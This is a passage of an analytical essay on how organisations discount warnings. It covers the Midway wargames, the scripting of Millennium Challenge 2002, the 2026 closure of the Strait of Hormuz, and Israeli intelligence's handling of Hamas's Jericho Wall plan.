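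Parshall and Tully did more than anyone to discredit the only known witness to the familiar story, yet *Shattered Sword* still condemns the games as "four days of scripted silliness" and a mockery of professional staff work. The general charge that the staff treated the games as a formality may well be right, but the story's details about the dice and the nine hits are much less certain.

Ugaki's ruling is also defensible even if Fuchida told the truth. On 4 June, B-17 bombers from Midway found the Japanese carriers and attacked from high altitude, as in the game, but hit no ships. The other aircraft based on the atoll scored no hits either. Dive-bombers from the American carriers wrecked Akagi, Kaga and Soryu that morning. The Naval War College Museum concludes that Ugaki's ruling was sound because bombers flying level at high altitude could rarely hit a moving warship.

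That defence relies on a battle that Ugaki had not yet seen, so hindsight bias favours the planner here. Ugaki may have known from experience how inaccurate such bombing was, but the reasons the museum itself reports were that the Americans would not be so aggressive and that the carriers could defend themselves. If so, even a correct number of hits would have come from the assumption that the game was supposed to test.

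The disallowed carrier sortie is less well sourced than the bomb hits, but it would be more damaging if it happened as Cox describes. The sortie contradicted the belief that the Americans would have to be lured out, and an umpire who thought it improbable could still have let the players see its consequences.

The fleet continued its wargames after these rulings. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009) describes a final round aboard the Yamato that ended on 25 May and exposed a gap in the plan for searching the ocean by air. The staff could evidently recognise a fault in the plan, at least in its search patterns, but by then they had two days left before the carriers, including Akagi, sailed on 27 May.

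### How Millennium Challenge was meant to work

Millennium Challenge had a much larger staff and left far better records. It ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Some moved real troops and ships at nine sites, and others worked with computer simulations at 17 more. Congress had ordered it, and it was designed and run by U.S. Joint Forces Command, the headquarters responsible for developing ways for the armed services to fight together. Garamone (2002) opened *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, an official news story from the week before it began, by observing that combat is the wrong place to find out that a theory of warfare doesn't work.

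The theory was "rapid decisive operations", the idea that a well-informed force can end a war quickly by attacking whatever holds the enemy together, without first wearing down its army. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers 2002), an article by an analyst at the command, sets out the hypothesis. A stronger joint headquarters would use a detailed study of the enemy as a system, called an operational net assessment, and then choose actions for their effect on the enemy's behaviour, an approach called effects-based operations. These methods would allow the American force of 2007 to win rapidly against "a determined 2007 enemy", so any test of the hypothesis depended on Red being determined.

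General William Kernan, who headed the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead Red. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials for *Millennium Challenge*, reports that Kernan wanted Van Riper for being "devious". Van Riper had complained about the command's previous exercise, in 2001, when the control group announced that Blue had destroyed all 21 of Red's buried missiles even though Blue's commander never knew where they were. He was promised that the next exercise would be honest free play. On the eve of Millennium Challenge, Kernan told the press that it was free play and that Red could win.

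Red was an unnamed country on a gulf, generally taken to be Iran or Iraq. After an earthquake, a general in its south had broken away from the government, seized some disputed islands and begun charging passing ships for protection. Van Riper played this general with a staff of 90. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led Blue with a staff of 350, and had orders to reopen the shipping lanes and deal with Red's chemical and biological weapons. A control group under Gary Luck, a retired Army general, refereed between the two sides.

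In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) lists the limits placed on Red before the exercise began and says how much he thought each one mattered. Blue's first ships and troops reached the Gulf unopposed because the controllers ruled out mines and attacks on the way. Blue also had weapons that did not exist yet. It fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first 50, due in 2008, had arrived a year early. Van Riper considered some limits less serious, and thought that the pro-Blue bias of the exercise's invented news network, for instance, would have only a minor influence on the assessment.

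### The opening strike

By 27 July Van Riper, the Red general, had decided that Blue was going to attack. The United States had announced a policy of pre-emption that summer, and Blue had sent him eight demands to meet by ten o'clock that morning. Two attempts to open talks had failed. On 26 July, about two thirds of the aircraft he planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. He wrote that when a second group of amphibious ships, which carry landing troops, came through the strait early on 27 July, he "saw no option except to strike Blue first".

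Red had sent its orders only by means that Blue could not intercept. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and airfield towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper summarising a New York Times report, adds that Red's ships and planes had carried out harmless-looking manoeuvres for several days and that the signal to attack was a code word in the morning call to prayer. Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and rammed Blue's fleet with speedboats packed with explosives. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

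Blue had some warning. Van Riper quotes an intelligence assessment from the exercise, dated 15 July, that flights over water by several aircraft at once were consistent with training to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from sea and air almost simultaneously. He asked why Blue had not drawn the conclusion in its net assessment. Somebody had recognised this adverse scenario and written it down, but that had not changed where Blue put its ships.

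Sources disagree on how many ships Blue lost. Zenko gives 19, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Jones gives the same total in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, a 2024 Washington Post article. *Millennium Challenge 2002*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives 16, made up of one carrier, ten cruisers and five of Blue's six amphibious ships. OODA Loop, drawing on the newsletter Inside the Pentagon, gives 16 as the size of the fleet Van Riper attacked, so somebody may have mistaken the number of targets for the number of losses. Officers at the time refused to give a figure. Robert Oakley, a former ambassador who played Red's head of state, said only that Red "sank a lot of the fleet".

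Van Riper's report is more useful than these totals because its table compares two judgements of what happened to each ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience, who had commanded a firefighting and damage-control training unit, assessed the missile hits recorded by the simulation and counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They listed as fully operational several vessels that the officer considered destroyed or out of action.

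An error in the simulation had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When this was discovered, the expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the most generous correction possible for Blue. This reduced Blue's losses by only one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

According to Van Riper, the controllers worked out their figure of four from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". He puts these words in quotation marks without saying who used them. Jones adds that an adjudicator held that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare. If the controllers had based their figure on realism, though, they could have moved the ships, corrected the defences and recalculated the damage, and the result might not have matched the number of ships the schedule required.

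### From free play to script

During the exercise's night shift, from 9 pm to 9 am, the rules barred Red from starting any significant attack except in response to Blue. The controllers' reported reason was a shortage of staff, but Van Riper expected the restriction to affect the assessment significantly. At 5.17 pm on 28 July the controllers replaced it with more detailed rules, which banned Red from moving its ships at night. At 3.40 am on 29 July they replaced those rules too. Both sides could now move, but on land "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may". Jones describes this as a general ban on Red's starting fights, but the rule covered only the night shift, and Red's ships could still attack if moving Blue ships came within range. Van Riper thought the changes themselves mainly distracted Red's staff and did little harm to the evaluation of the concepts. According to Zenko,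 the command acknowledged in its final report that the changes caused confusion and may have given Blue an advantage.

A more serious intervention began on 29 July, when the exercise director started sending instructions about Red's forces to the officer playing Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The director's reason was that Blue had "not set conditions" for its landings. Real paratroopers and Marines were waiting to carry out the landings, so Red's simulated forces had to be placed where they would allow them to go ahead.

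One of the messages that Van Riper copied lists Red's remaining air-defence and coastal missile units and has many of them "illuminating", or transmitting on radar and so revealing their positions. In the first phase they were to "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If enough of them survived to be a problem, they were to be switched off in the second phase. The writer noted beside the coastal missile entry that this might be overkill, but that a corridor was needed. A message that evening reported that staff had worked most of the day to set conditions for Blue to proceed.

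Van Riper wrote that from this date Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy commander. In Zenko's account, Van Riper confronted Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told the Red team to follow the chief of staff's orders and stepped down to become an adviser. The two accounts are compatible. Some newspapers reported that he quit in protest, but they left out that the director had already taken over his decisions. Zenko also reports that the control group banned Red from firing on the transport aircraft bringing in Blue's troops.

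Red had chemical weapons, and on 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused to allow this because it did not fit the character created for the Red general. Van Riper replied in his report that the character he had been given was clearly willing to use chemical weapons in exactly that case. On 1 August the officer then running Red made a second request. This time the controllers said that the exercise was classified only as secret and that Blue's response would involve more highly classified material. On 3 August Blue's senior mentor took control of where Red kept the weapons.

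In September Kernan gave a third reason. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*, a blog post that quotes the command's press briefings at length, reports him saying that commanders would never send troops into a contaminated area and would wait for the chemicals to disperse. The exercise had the real units for only 36 hours, so it could not wait. All three reasons may be true, but only the first is about whether the enemy would use chemical weapons, and the Red general's character brief, as Van Riper describes it, contradicted that reason.

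By 5 August Blue was planning to assault four islands but had worked out that it could not gather enough troops to overcome the defenders. The controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of the islands, leaving Blue with two to attack. Van Riper offered three possible explanations for Blue's shortfall. The simulation might have failed to record Red's earlier losses properly, leaving more defenders than there should have been, which would excuse the controllers' instruction. Alternatively, the designers might have made Red too strong, or Blue's net assessment might have failed to identify where Blue should concentrate its forces.

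Blue also wanted to kill the Red general, but its sensors could not find him in the simulation. From 5 August the staff scripted his location each day, and his simulated death took place on 9 August, as planned.

### The case for carrying on

Luck telephoned Kernan after the strike to say that Van Riper had "slimed all of the ships", and Kernan ordered the control group to refloat them. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko. Troops from the 82nd Airborne Division and the 1st Marine Regiment had left their normal training for landings that the exercise was partly meant to examine, and the war in Afghanistan limited how long the services could spare ships and aircraft. General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that if Red killed him on the first day, he could sit idle for 13 days, or the controllers could bring him back to life and get 13 more days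 of experiment out of him.

(Pace was speaking loosely. By Van Riper's dates, the strike came no earlier than the fourth day.)

Kernan also distinguished an experiment from an exercise. An experiment has a list of things to try, and this one had 11 major concepts and dozens of smaller initiatives. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, his deputy, said that anything this large needs some scripting to come together. Mayer agreed that Van Riper had been free in some parts and constrained in others, but denied that anybody had manipulated the results. One officer told the New York Times that organisers can't stop a whole game "when one side gets too clever". Kernan conceded that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid if the event was judged as an exercise, and said he wished he had not used the words "free play".

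The command also had reasons to doubt the sinkings. Kernan said that the Navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon, but the real amphibious ships had to stay in fixed lanes clear of commercial traffic, so the simulation placed the fleet close to Red's shore. Blue could not safely use the fleet's automatic defences there because they fired on airliners, merchant ships and Blue's own troops. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment's concepts, added that a fault in the simulation had left the naval staff unaware of a pre-emptive strike that their commander knew was coming.

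These points weaken any claim that Red's plan would have sunk a real American carrier group. The expert's revised damage table addresses only one fault in the simulation, not the argument about distance. But a fleet landing troops must eventually approach the shore, and ships in the narrow Strait of Hormuz, at the centre of the 2026 war in the Gulf, have little room to keep their distance. The sensible response to both arguments would have been to replay the opening with the ships further out, perhaps using only the simulation after the troops had gone home.

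Zenko describes Van Riper as a well-known sceptic of the theories on trial, who set out to win outright to expose their weaknesses. Bell, whose fleet he sank, thought Van Riper had done exactly what Red should do. Bell called the loss "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson". He used what he had learned to fend off Red's later attacks, and it led him to set up, by his own estimate, at least 20 red teams in later commands.

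### Resetting a game and claiming its result

The director of the port's flood exercise may have a good reason to restart the pumps, such as letting people practise an evacuation. But a press release saying the exercise had confirmed the port's flood defences would still be false.

By this test, bringing Kaga back for the Fiji game is the least troubling decision that the Japanese umpires are said to have made. That game needed carriers, and players could practise the operation without believing that Kaga was unsinkable. But cutting nine hits to three, or declaring the American sortie impossible, changed the answer to the question that the first game was meant to settle.

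Refloating Blue's ships in 2002 was also defensible, but Joint Forces Command then made claims that the reset exercise could not support. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, its spokesman, Captain John Carman, said the exercise had validated all the major concepts and that recommendations on doctrine, training and procurement would go to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Zenko reports that other officials said the same at press conferences. Yet the hypothesis concerned a determined enemy, and from 29 July the controllers had been deciding which of Red's radars would be switched on for Blue to destroy.

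The command's formal advice was more careful than its spokesman's statements. Nextgov's *Millennium Challenge IDs systems* (2002) reports that on 17 September Kernan named two key concepts and some information systems for "immediate investment" and said others needed more work. *X. Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006) notes that by 30 October the command was listing effects-based operations among the ideas that needed refinement. Myers wanted the armed forces to buy a shared information-exchange system immediately but to revamp effects-based operations. He also wrote that the existing joint force could not conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale desired.

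This division makes some sense. Even with a scripted enemy, officers can test whether a shared network helps headquarters talk to each other, though not how it copes with an enemy who avoids electronic messages. They can't test whether a theory predicts an opponent's reactions if they write those reactions themselves. Van Riper also confined his verdict to the larger concepts, saying that Red could not observe the technical and procedural initiatives. But Myers wrote that most participants thought the exercise had succeeded in determining whether the force could conduct rapid decisive operations during that decade, the question that depended most on Red.

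The wording of the experiment's plan may have made such claims easier to make. As Van Riper quotes it, the plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, and did not mention abandoning it. Under that definition, almost any outcome of the game would have counted as a success, including the loss of the fleet. Officials could truthfully report that the experiment had succeeded without having shown that the concept worked.

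U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise a major milestone and the most realistic assessment of the concepts up to that time. It also states, in a passage that Zenko quotes, that Red's free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". This admission is the strongest evidence in the case, because it agrees with Van Riper on the central fact and comes from the organisation with the most reason to deny it.

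Suppressing a result is different from discounting it. Controllers who write that they are adjusting numbers to "set force ratios" have not convinced themselves that Blue won a fair fight, so Bénabou's spreading hope is a poor explanation for what they did. They knew what they were changing and had a timetable to meet. It is less clear what the officials who then spoke of validation believed. Some may have known little about the daily scripting, or may have meant only that the new equipment worked. Zenko thinks that the command and the office of Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, were determined to validate the ideas behind Rumsfeld's military reforms. That would fit an organisation protecting its purpose, but no document in Zenko's account shows anybody ordering a false claim.

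On 12 August Van Riper emailed friends that the exercise had been scripted to ensure a Blue win. Somebody leaked the email to the Army Times, which published an article on 16 August. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) excerpts that article, and Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) quotes Pace's reply on 20 August that the money was "well spent". Van Riper gave six copies of his full report to the command's senior leaders, and told Zenko that he never received feedback.

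The public waited much longer for the evidence. Zenko dates the release of the command's final report to 2010 and Jones to 2012. Jones requested Van Riper's report in 2013, while working at the National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government records. Five agencies reviewed it over the next eleven years before the Pentagon declassified part of it (National Security Archive, 2024). Some of the secrecy was justified because the report discusses weapons and intelligence methods, but Van Riper told Jones that officials "could have declassified it the next day" with the same passages blacked out. Until its release, the public could read his accusation and the command's denial, but not the table that lists Blue's sunken ships as fully operational.

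## The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

American officials had rehearsed a closure of the Strait of Hormuz for years before Iran closed it in March 2026. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and before the war about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through it. The intelligence agencies had described the danger in public and, by most accounts, had also warned the president. Yet the warning seems to have had little influence on the war plan, even without an intervention like the one in Millennium Challenge 2002, when the controllers refloated the fleet.

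### From the drill to the blockade

In mid-February 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard held live-fire drills off the coast, officially named "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump*, reprinted from the New York Times, calls the exercise "a flashing red warning light". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and President Donald Trump called for the fall of the government. Within days, Iranian boats, missiles and drones had brought commercial shipping almost to a halt.

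In April the United States began a blockade of Iran's own shipping. The two governments reached an agreement in June, but it collapsed in July and Iran resumed its attacks on ships. *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) described traffic on 14 August as close to a standstill. In November an Iranian security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Ties Hormuz Reopening to Seven Conditions, Denies Reports of Talks* (2026).

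On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported 33 strikes on commercial shipping in November. About 138 ships a day used the strait before the war. The 6 per cent figure in the title counts only ships that broadcast their position, so it exaggerates the fall in trade. Tan's *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (2026) noted in September that Gulf producers were still exporting oil on tankers with their transponders off.

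### What the president had heard

Dennis Ross, a senior national security official under President Barack Obama, told the New York Times that in wargames on Iran "the first thing we focused on was the strait". Participants said they repeatedly concluded that Iran would respond to a major American attack by closing the strait. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had run or joined several such games, said that reopening it by force would take at least one Army division on the Iranian coast, searching for weapons almost door to door.

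Ross and Pollack were speaking after the closure, when it is easy to remember having foreseen it. But the intelligence agencies had already put part of the same view in writing. The Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe and Tulsi Gabbard dance around whether Trump was properly briefed* quotes their 2025 threat assessment, which listed disrupting energy shipments through the strait among the things Iran's forces could do. That passage covers only Iran's capabilities, but on 18 March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agencies had long judged that Iran "would likely hold the Strait of Hormuz as leverage".

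Senator Angus King asked whether anyone had told the president about this assessment before the attack. Gabbard did not answer the question, but said the Pentagon had taken "preemptive planning measures" because of the assessment (Office of Senator Angus King, *Intelligence Officials Tell Senator King They Assessed Iran Would Likely Hold*, 2026).

*Trump was warned of likely Iranian retaliation on Gulf allies, sources say* (Landay, Stewart and Banco, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who said officials had briefed Trump that Tehran would probably try to close the strait. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) summarises a fuller account that the Wall Street Journal published in August. According to that account, Trump called Gabbard to the Oval Office days before the attack and asked whether a full-scale assault was the right move. She warned that killing Khamenei could produce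 a harder-line government, and that Iran would probably close the strait and strike American forces and allies. Senior military leaders separately cautioned Trump about casualties, weapons stockpiles and the readiness of overstretched forces.

The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* draws on the same Journal report, so the two articles do not corroborate each other. It adds that Vice-President JD Vance argued for negotiating first. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told Trump several times that they could manage any complications.

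The Journal's sources spoke six months into a war that had gone badly, and people who attended those meetings had a reason to stress how much warning they had given. But White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt also said in March that the president "was fully briefed" on a possible closure, as Fox News' *Hegseth takes aim at CNN's Iran coverage* reports. Leavitt was defending the administration that the Journal's sources were damaging, so their agreement makes the briefing itself hard to doubt.

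Trump's best-known expression of surprise, "Nobody expected that" on 16 March, doesn't contradict this, because he was talking about Iran's strikes on Gulf states. Unnamed sources told Landay and colleagues that those strikes had also been on the agencies' list of possible outcomes. In *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, Ewers and Tabatabai say Trump still had a point, because analysts had expected Iran to strike only some of the Gulf states and it hit all six on the first day.

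### Four reasons to expect no closure

The White House has not published its planning, so accounts of its assumptions draw on officials' public remarks, leaks and the guesses of former officials. The New York Times account attributes to Trump or his aides several beliefs that would each have made a long closure seem unlikely.

One was that Iran's government might fall before it could act. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had assured Trump that it could be toppled, and in January American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a single raid. But RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from a British defence institute, cites reports that the CIA had judged weeks earlier that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard could replace Khamenei. John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, reportedly called the options for regime change "farcical". Khamenei's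 son Mojtaba took over and on 12 March announced that the strait would stay closed.

Trying to bring down Iran's government also made a closure more likely. When Iran threatened the strait in late 2011, Obama sent Khamenei a secret warning of a severe military response, and Iran backed down. Ross concluded that its leaders would not risk their survival for the strait. In 2026 their survival was already at risk, so they had much less to lose by closing it. Pollack thinks this is why they did.

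Another belief was that closing the strait would ruin Iran. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called closure "economic suicide for them" in a television interview in June 2025 (Ward, 2025). Iran did depend on the strait for its oil exports, and many specialists partly agreed with Rubio. Ewers and Tabatabai had warned in 2020 that Tehran was preparing to rely less on the strait, but they write that most analysts still expected Iran to close it only as a last resort.

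Rubio's argument held only if a closure stopped Iranian tankers too. Instead, Iran attacked some ships, charged others a toll and let its own through. Iranian oil kept moving for weeks, until the American blockade in April. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) reports that the blockade was choking Iran's economy by September. The closure therefore became very expensive for Iran, but only after the United States responded, and Iran was still attacking ships in early December.

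The administration also seems to have expected help. Washington Examiner's *Rubio says it would be ‘suicidal’ for Iran to close Strait* quotes Rubio as saying in June 2025 that "the whole world would come against them" if Iran did so. Many countries refused when Trump asked them to help reopen the strait, and there had been little basis for counting on them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 12 March that the plan had always included a chance of escorts by the US Navy "or perhaps an international coalition", a much weaker expectation than Rubio's. RUSI's commentators add that a government relying on European navies would not have alienated its European allies first.

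In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and Iran's parliament threatened to close the strait, but it stayed open. Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues write in *Trump administration underestimated Iran war’s impact on Strait of Hormuz*, a CNN report based largely on unnamed sources, that this strengthened administration officials' view that closure would hurt Iran more than the United States.

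The episode was evidence against the idea that Iran would close the strait after any attack. But it could not show whether Iran would never close the strait or would close it only if the government's survival were at stake. Under both theories, ships keep moving after a limited raid on nuclear sites. The theories differ only on what happens after an attack like the one in February. The engineers who accepted each damaged O-ring on the space shuttle made a similar mistake when they treated survival under milder conditions as evidence about harsher ones.

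### A closure without a minefield

Most analysts had long assumed that Iran would close the strait by laying dozens or even hundreds of mines. Because mines are indiscriminate, a minefield would have stopped Iran's own tankers too, which made it plausible that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. Mining was therefore a guiding assumption, and planners who got the method wrong would also misjudge how long Iran could afford to keep the strait closed.

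Iran relied mainly on missiles fired from the shore and on cheap drones. Two weeks into the war, Hegseth told reporters that there was "no clear evidence" of new mines (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). Mines played some part later. By August the US Navy had cleared mines from the strait, and an unnamed official said that this largely neutralised one of Iran's main sources of leverage (Axios, *Rubio tells allies U.S. shifting from strikes to sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The autumn attacks suggest that Iran had enough leverage without mines.

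It is less certain that the armed forces overlooked drones. The New York Times points out that Admiral Brad Cooper, who was about to take over US Central Command, spoke to senators about mine warfare in June 2025 without mentioning drones. But The National's *Iran's proxies could go 'underground' to gain new advantage* (2025) reports that the senators had asked him about mines. One of CNN's unnamed sources also said that recent wargames had identified ships crowded into narrow waters, within range of missiles and drones, as one of the biggest risks to the military, so at least some players had imagined something close to what happened.

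The emphasis on mines may have changed Iran's methods. American forces attacked its minelayers from the start, and CBS News reported that Cooper told senators in May that they had destroyed more than 90 per cent of Iran's 8,000 mines. Losing so many could have pushed Iran towards missiles and drones. If so, the preparation against mines worked, but it left Iran using weapons that could close the strait to everyone else while its own tankers sailed through.

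### A small room

According to CNN's sources, officials from the Treasury and the Department of Energy attended some of the planning meetings, but their agencies' forecasts were "secondary considerations". Trump relied on a few close advisers, which sidelined the usual debate between departments about how closing the strait would affect the economy. Oil was plentiful at the time and American production was at a record high. The administration reportedly focused more on how markets would respond once the Iranian threat had permanently ended.

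Most of the staff who would normally have organised that debate had left. Campbell (2026) writes in *The “Anti-Strategic President” Needs to Revive a Policy Process to Resolve Iran* that the White House sent home 160 specialists on loan to the National Security Council in January 2025. That May it dismissed many dozens more officials, including the senior director for Israel and Iran, whose post was still vacant in August 2026. A recently departed council staff member told Campbell that only four or five senior officials were advising Trump on Iran, and that no working-level process informed their decisions.

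Campbell, a former Pentagon official, wants the council rebuilt, and the staff member is anonymous, but the dismissals are public knowledge. The president evidently received a warning, and the dismissals may help explain why it stayed so general. A small group can be told that Iran will probably close the strait, but it takes specialists from several departments to work out which ships Iran would let through, how insurers would react and what each month would cost. The same reduced staff had been in place for the June 2025 strikes, and Iran did not respond to those by closing the strait, so senior officials may have concluded that they could manage without the dismissed staff.

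### The White House's reply

The administration says it was prepared. On 13 March, Hegseth said "We planned for it" and explained that destroying Iran's navy was a primary objective because Iran had threatened shipping for 40 years. The president's staff later pointed to more than 40 minelaying vessels that American forces had destroyed. Two named Republican senators supported the administration in the White House's *CNN Is Lying to Undermine Operation Epic Fury’s Crushing Success* (2026). One of them, Tim Sheehy, had attended a classified briefing and called it "categorically false" that officials had not planned for a closure.

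Sheehy was answering CNN's most damaging claim. Three unnamed sources had told CNN that senior officials admitted to lawmakers that they had not planned for a closure in response to the strikes. CNN then clarified that, according to one official, the lawmakers had heard about long-standing military plans for a major disruption, but that multiple sources had seen no sign of any near-term solution.

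On-the-record statements by officials support the narrower claim. On 12 March Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said of naval escorts for tankers, "We're simply not ready". He said the armed forces were busy destroying Iran's weapons and the factories that made them. Hegseth described this as a deliberate sequence. He and Wright may both be right, since the plan was to destroy what threatened the ships and then escort them. Such a plan can work if the first stage is quick, but nine months later Iran could still attack a ship a day.

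### Discounted or accepted

A government that goes to war knowing that it may lose a shipping route may have judged the danger accurately and decided that its aims justified the risk. Wright defended the war this way, saying that people have to suffer "short-term pain for the long-term gain". Accepting a risk can be reckless, but it differs from discounting one because the decision-maker is using an honest estimate.

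An honest estimate of a threat has to include how long the harm would last as well as how likely it is. Suppose a government values what it hopes to gain from an attack at 100 units, and thinks a closure of the strait is 80 per cent likely and would do 5 units of harm a week. If it expects the closure to last six weeks, the expected harm is 24 units and the attack looks worthwhile. If it expects 40 weeks, the expected harm is 160 units, which is more than the gain. Both estimates use the same probability, so a president could have fully believed the intelligence on whether Iran would close the strait and still have given the scenario far too little weight.

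Trump had set a limit of six weeks for the whole war, according to Ynet, and by early December it had lasted 40 weeks. In June 2025 Cooper had told senators that historically "nothing happens quickly" in mine warfare, and that they should think in "weeks and months, not days". On the evidence published so far, officials accepted the likelihood of a closure but discounted how long it might last. That conclusion relies on the administration's public optimism, however, and a president may publicly promise a short war while expecting a longer one.

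The government's actions before 28 February are better evidence. RUSI's commentators argue that if the administration had expected wide retaliation, it would probably have moved more air defences to the Gulf states, and that if it had expected trouble in the strait, it might have prioritised the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats over Iran's larger warships as targets. Landay and colleagues report that the government did not order diplomatic staff out of several embassies in the region until the strikes had begun. Ratcliffe told senators that the Pentagon and the State Department had taken protective measures in advance, and they may have done so at other posts.

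Secrecy is an innocent explanation for some of these gaps. The attack depended on surprise, and emptying embassies or asking allies for minesweepers might have given it away. But secrecy would not have stopped economists at the Treasury and the Department of Energy from estimating the cost of a six-month closure, or naval staff from working out how many escorts it would require. If such estimates reached the president before the attack, he accepted the risk. But if Hegseth and Caine had nothing comparable behind their assurance that they could manage any complications, he was relying on their confidence.

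## Israel and the Hamas attack plan, 2018 to 2023

Israel had been caught by surprise before after trusting a confident estimate of what its enemies would do. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and broke through thinly held Israeli lines. Military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, a state inquiry, found that intelligence chiefs had clung to this "conception" while evidence against it accumulated.

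Military intelligence then set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments. It is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely", and is usually known in English as the Devil's Advocate Unit. On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the surprise attack of 1973, Hamas, the Palestinian movement that had governed Gaza since 2007, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had had an outline of the Hamas plan for five years. In the war that followed the attack, Israeli forces killed tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza.

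In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) quotes Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar of the 1973 war, who says that many people inside military intelligence gave warning in 1973 and its chief, Eli Zeira, ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A devil's advocate unit gives dissenters a way around a stubborn chief, but it is less clear what the unit can do when nearly everyone agrees with the chief.

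### A plan in two versions

Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to DW's summary of the army's findings. Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after becoming Hamas's leader in Gaza in 2017. It called for a surprise assault on the Gaza Division, which guards the border, and for taking hostages. Israeli intelligence obtained an outline in 2018. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on testimony to an army review committee, reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard about it that year. In May 2022 military intelligence acquired a much more detailed version, which the army came to call Jericho Wall.

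The army's Operations Directorate held only two discussions of the plan in 2022. Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, describes a classified General Staff meeting on 27 July at which Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, then head of operations, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan. Nobody carried out the order. Finkelman had also concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise if Israel mistook its attack preparations for a drill or for a nervous reaction to something Israel had done. At three in the morning on 7 October 2023 Finkelman, by then in charge of the southern front, reportedly misread Hamas's preparations in both of these ways.

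Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall saw it as a framework for building up forces, describing what Hamas hoped to be able to do one day. Armies keep many plans that they never use, so this was a sensible first reading. According to Ynetnews, Raad Saad, who wrote the plan and was head of operations in Hamas's military wing, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas. Sinwar and another commander removed him from the post.

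But if the plan was for building up forces, it became less reassuring as those forces grew. Hamas held exercises in which its fighters practised taking over villages and bases. In the year before the attack, it also improved its rocket barrages, its engineers' ability to breach the barrier, and the explosive drones it could use against observation posts. The officers who read the plan as a build-up therefore had reason to look for such changes and to reconsider when they appeared.

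Some of the officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack didn't know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. This mattered because a plan that Hamas had kept and refined for five years was stronger evidence of its intentions than a new one would have been. People familiar with the discussions told Ynetnews that Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, might have requested and received more troops if its senior commanders had known the plan's age.

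Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, didn't learn of the plan until about two weeks into the war. He had previously headed military intelligence and Southern Command, but nobody at Southern Command mentioned the plan when he visited as the new chief of staff in January 2023. Hamas had considered attacking at Passover in 2023, and Zitun notes that Halevi spent a night of that holiday at Kissufim, an army base beside Gaza.

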